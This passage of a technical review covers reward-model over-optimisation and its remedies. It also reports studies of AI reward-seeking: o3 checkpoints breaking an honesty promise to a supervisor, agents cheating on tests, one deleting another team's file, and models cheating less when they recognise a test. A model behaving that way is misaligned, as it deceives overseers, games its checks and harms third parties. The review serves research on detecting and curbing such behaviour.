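To test the rule, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the reference and had it label 300 pairs of answers to each of 1,000 prompts. They trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of these pairs. They sampled 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest reference reward that each proxy reached at any value of N.

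The height of this peak rose almost linearly with √(ln M). For the smallest proxy with noiseless labels, √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in height, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. Growth was also slow when noise changed a third of the labels, and when the researchers reweighted the answers by e^(r/β) instead of picking the best one.

The evidence for the exact formula is weaker. ln M explained 99.0% of the variation for the smallest proxy, and it fitted slightly better than √(ln M) when the labels were noisy, but √(ln M) fitted significantly better for the two larger proxies with noiseless labels. Each fit used only ten reward models, and the two curves have nearly the same shape over this range.

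The fits also describe the height of the peak, not the divergence at which it occurs, so they do not test the rule for choosing K. The researchers added data by adding prompts, so the effect of more comparisons cannot be separated from the effect of more varied ones. They did not train a policy, so the fits do not cover the rare answers that reinforcement learning can make common.

### Penalties, early stopping and caution

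A developer without a reliable formula for the peak can limit over-optimisation in several ways. A KL penalty is the standard choice, but it holds back good changes as well as bad ones. Early stopping adds almost no computation but needs a signal that tracks quality, such as fresh human comparisons or, for rubric rewards, the self-internalisation gap. The developer can also train on pessimistic scores, such as those from the ensembles described earlier. Aouad and colleagues cite a 2023 proof that a policy trained on the best-fitting reward can fail where one trained on a pessimistic version succeeds, provided the data cover good behaviour.

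*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) proposes steering the policy away from narrow peaks in the reward. Two nearly identical answers should have similar true quality. Suppose their true rewards differ by at most 0.5, but the reward model scores them three points apart. It then predicts that people will prefer the higher-scoring one 95% of the time, when the true figure is at most 62%. A policy that settles on a narrow peak is therefore probably exploiting an error in the reward model.

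The gradient measures how steeply the reward changes as the policy's parameters change. It tends to be large around a narrow peak and small on a broad one, so the method maximises

average reward − γ × (size of the gradient)²

Computing the penalty exactly would take a lot of computation. Ackermann and colleagues approximate it by calculating the gradient, moving the parameters slightly along it, and recalculating the gradient on the same answers. In one of their set-ups, this raised the update time from 60 to 150 milliseconds, but generating the answers took 7.4 seconds, so the total time barely changed.

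They compared the method against a KL penalty, no safeguard, and reference resets, which regularly replace the penalty's starting policy with the current one. The policies were Qwen2.5 models. The chat columns show how often an AI judge preferred the policy's answer to a reference answer, and the mathematics columns show accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school-level problems.

| Safeguard | Chat, 3B | Maths rewarded by AI judge, 0.5B | Maths rewarded by AI judge, 1.5B | Maths rewarded by automatic check, 0.5B |
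|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 26.3 | 3.0 | 37.5 | 3.0 |
| None | 44.2 | 20.7 | 1.9 | 52.1 |
| KL penalty | 52.8 | 24.2 | 55.5 | 44.2 |
| Reference resets | 49.2 | – | – | – |
| Gradient regularisation | 59.2 | 41.0 | 67.8 | 56.2 |

The AI judge in the mathematics runs was a small model with access to the correct answer. Without a safeguard, the 0.5B policy still learned to exploit it with extra brackets and invented formatting tags. The KL penalty helped when the reward came from this judge but lowered accuracy when the reward came from an automatic check, which gave the policy less to exploit.

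Ackermann and colleagues tuned the strength of each safeguard separately, so the comparison is reasonably fair. But they used early stopping in all the chat runs and did not test it as a safeguard on its own. In the 0.5B mathematics run without a safeguard, accuracy peaked early, so stopping at the peak would have avoided some of the loss. They did not compare gradient regularisation with pessimistic scores, and their largest policy had three billion parameters.

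Reference resets give some insight into why gradient regularisation works. The earlier formula for the best policy under a KL penalty implies that i rounds of resets should lead to the same policy as a single run with the penalty divided by i. In a summarisation task, however, resets raised a one-billion-parameter policy's win rate from 62.2% to 78.1%, and no fixed penalty matched them. After the reward stopped rising in each round, the gradient shrank and the reward model became more accurate on the policy's answers. The path training takes therefore seems to matter, as well as how far the policy moves.

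The theory assumes continuous actions, while language models choose discrete tokens. It also assumes that similar answers have similar true rewards, but changing one digit can make a correct mathematical answer wrong. The method may miss errors that change the reward gradually. For example, a bonus of 0.02 points per word creates a long, gentle slope instead of a narrow peak, and a policy could follow it without producing a large gradient. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that the method could favour broad peaks in the wrong place, though they did not see this happen.

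### Retraining during the run

Retraining tries to correct the reward model's errors, which all these safeguards leave in place. The developer pauses training, samples answers from the current policy, has people or a stronger judge compare them, and updates the reward model on the old and new comparisons together. If the policy has learned to pad its answers, the new data will contain padded answers that lost to shorter ones. Labelling 500 pairs every 100 steps would require 5,000 labels over a run of 1,000 steps.

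In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues collected comparisons throughout training. When they instead trained the reward model only on early behaviour, a Pong policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely long rallies.

Choosing comparisons as training proceeds can also make each label more useful. Suppose every response suits the prompt and the labels are noiseless. With 10,000 comparisons, Aouad and colleagues' method ranks 141 responses, the best of which is about 2.6 standard deviations above average. A knockout tournament, which pairs winners with winners, uses the same number of comparisons to find the best of 10,001 responses, which is about 3.85 standard deviations above average. Aouad and colleagues' theory doesn't cover this kind of adaptive collection, which they list as future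 work.

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *RLAnything*, go further and update the policy, the reward model and the training tasks together. They mainly study agents that use a computer or play text-based household games. An automatic check gives each attempt an outcome of +1 or −1. A generative reward model also judges every step three times as +1 or −1. The reward for a step is

step reward = outcome + λ × average of the three judgements

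and each judgement earns

judgement reward = step reward × judgement

Suppose an attempt fails and the reward model gives one of its steps three judgements of +1, +1 and −1. With λ = 1, the step reward is −1 for the failure plus the mean judgement of 0.33, or −0.67. The two favourable judgements each receive −0.67 and the unfavourable one receives +0.67, so training makes the reward model more critical of such steps. The outcome check supplies the supervision, so this needs no new human labels.

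The system also adjusts task difficulty. A language model rewrites a task to be harder if the policy succeeds in more than 80% of attempts, or easier if it succeeds in fewer than 20%, using a summary of the mistakes that the reward model found. The system keeps the new version only if the policy's success rate moves in the intended direction without overshooting. The reward model learns little from very easy or very hard tasks, because nearly all attempts at them have the same outcome.

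The table shows success rates as each part becomes trainable. "New" tasks are of kinds that the agent did not train on.

| What training updates | Computer use, familiar | Computer use, new | Household game, familiar | Household game, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40.4 | 16.1 | 39.0 | 44.9 |
| Policy | 48.3 | 19.8 | 51.1 | 59.3 |
| Policy and reward model | 49.6 | 20.0 | 55.6 | 61.8 |
| Policy, reward model and tasks | 52.1 | 21.3 | 60.2 | 63.6 |

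Most of the improvement came from training the policy against a fixed reward model. Updating the reward model added 4.5 points on familiar household tasks but only 0.2 on new computer tasks. The reward model's accuracy at judging steps in the household game did rise, from 47.0% to 56.4%, when all three parts were trainable. A stronger AI model supplied the correct labels.

### When the parts drift together

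Updating the policy, the reward model and the tasks together risks introducing an error that all three share. Suppose the reward model starts giving credit for saving a file whenever the agent says it has saved one. The training score then keeps rising as the policy learns to make such statements, missing files no longer appear in the summaries of its mistakes, and the rewritten tasks no longer target the problem.

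In RLAnything, the outcome check is the main protection against this. With λ = 1, the average of the three judgements can cancel the outcome but never outweigh it. With λ = 4, the failed step in the earlier example would receive −1 + 1.33, or +0.33, and the reward model would learn to score it positively. When Wang and colleagues trained the reward model with λ = 4 instead of 1, its accuracy at judging steps rose from 55.5% to 57.4%, but its accuracy at predicting outcomes fell from 62.4% to 60.2%.

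The protection is incomplete because training does not directly correct a reward model that is consistently wrong about some kind of step. The algorithm compares the three judgements of a step with each other, so if all three are the same, they earn the same reward and training changes nothing.

The outcome checks can also contribute to the problem. For coding, a language model writes both the new tasks and their unit tests. Wang and colleagues found that a stronger model could solve 94% to 97% of the accepted tasks at least once in 16 tries, which shows that most of the tasks are solvable but not that their unit tests reject wrong solutions.

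Success on fixed test tasks rose in all their experiments, which is good evidence that harmful drift did not dominate these runs. They did not plant errors in the outcome checks to see whether the system would amplify them. In one experiment they removed the outcome from the policy's reward, and the policy did better with the trained reward model's step scores alone than with outcomes alone. But that reward model had already been trained using outcome checks, so the result doesn't show that the system could run safely without those checks.

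A developer can look for drift by keeping a set of human-labelled answers out of training and having people label new answers from each stage. The developer can then check whether an updated reward model still ranks the old answers correctly and ranks the latest ones more accurately than its predecessor did. Comparing the average score before and after an update would not help, because Bradley–Terry scores have no fixed zero.

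### What optimisation does to the policy's aims

Strong optimisation can also change what guides a policy's behaviour. A policy may learn to do what its designers intend, or to work out what its grader rewards and do that. Policies of both kinds behave identically as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour, so neither the proxy reward nor an accurate reference reward can distinguish them.

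*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, separates the two by changing what a model has learned about its grader. The researchers fine-tune two copies of the model, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards completing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. In the other, the preferences are reversed. Both copies are given the same task. The more their behaviour differs in the direction of the grader's supposed preference, the more "reward-seeking" the model is. Stating the preference in the prompt would be simpler, but models often recognise such a statement as a test.

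The researchers applied this to checkpoints of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, taken from its reinforcement learning before any safety training. In one coding task, the model could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest with its supervisor.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise, grader said to reward task completion | Broke the promise, grader said to reward honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
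| Earlier | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

On 14 coding evaluations, sensitivity to the grader's supposed preferences in programming style also tended to rise during training. Sensitivity to the preferences of others, such as users and developers, changed comparatively little, so it is unlikely that later checkpoints had simply learned the documents better. Training a different model, gpt-oss-120b, to cheat on tests raised its average shift towards the grader's preferences from 33 to 86 points.

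The o3 results come from a single training run, and the trend was stronger on some evaluations than others. They also don't show how a released model would behave after safety training. But Højmark and colleagues warn that ordinary safety training may not remove reward-seeking, because a policy that correctly predicts what the grader will reward gets a full score. A better reward model would improve the policy's behaviour in training without necessarily changing what guides it.

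### Cheating rates of current models

The latest models from some developers rarely cheat in tests. In December 2026, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, listed cheating rates of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 1.1% for GPT-6.2 Sol. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of cases and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the test runs 25 scenarios across 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up storage deleted a large file that another team was still using. The seven lowest rates belonged to OpenAI and Anthropic models, while the older Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8% of cases.

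This suggests that developers can greatly reduce cheating, but it compares different models at one time, so it doesn't establish a trend. Earlier in the year, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found no clear relationship between capability and attempted cheating on its cybersecurity tests. Every model it analysed tried to cheat at least some of the time. Cheating rates also depend heavily on the test. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) reports rates between 0% and 13.9% for 13 earlier models.

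A low rate may also partly reflect a model's ability to recognise a test. In a tentative experiment described in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a task that tempted models to cheat and added one line saying it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while its predecessor's fell only from 57% to 53%. The experiment used a single environment, chosen because it was likely to show an effect. Still, a reward-seeking policy would also cheat less when a grader seemed to be looking for cheating.

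### Measurements that would settle when to stop

A developer could regularly have people compare the current policy's answers with those of the best earlier checkpoint. If people no longer prefer the newer answers, the cause could be the policy or the reward model. If people agree about which of the policy's latest answers are better, but the reward model ranks pairs of those answers little better than chance, the developer should return to the best checkpoint and retrain the reward model. If people cannot agree either, more labels of the same kind are unlikely to help, and the developer should stop optimising.

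For agents, the developer should also repeat the test with contrasting documents at each stage. If quality is still rising but behaviour increasingly depends on what the grader supposedly rewards, the higher score may not carry over to ungraded work. Nobody has established how large a difference is acceptable.

Aouad and colleagues' rule for the divergence budget needs a direct test with trained policies. Researchers could train reward models on 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 human comparisons drawn from the same prompts, run reinforcement learning well past the peak with several seeds each, and have people judge the checkpoints. If the rule holds for trained policies, each tenfold increase in data should move the peak by the same amount of KL divergence. Repeating the runs with gradient regularisation, pessimistic scores and retraining would show which of these methods raise the peak and which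 only delay the decline. For retraining, the comparison should count the new labels, since a reward model trained on the same total number of labels from the start might do as well.
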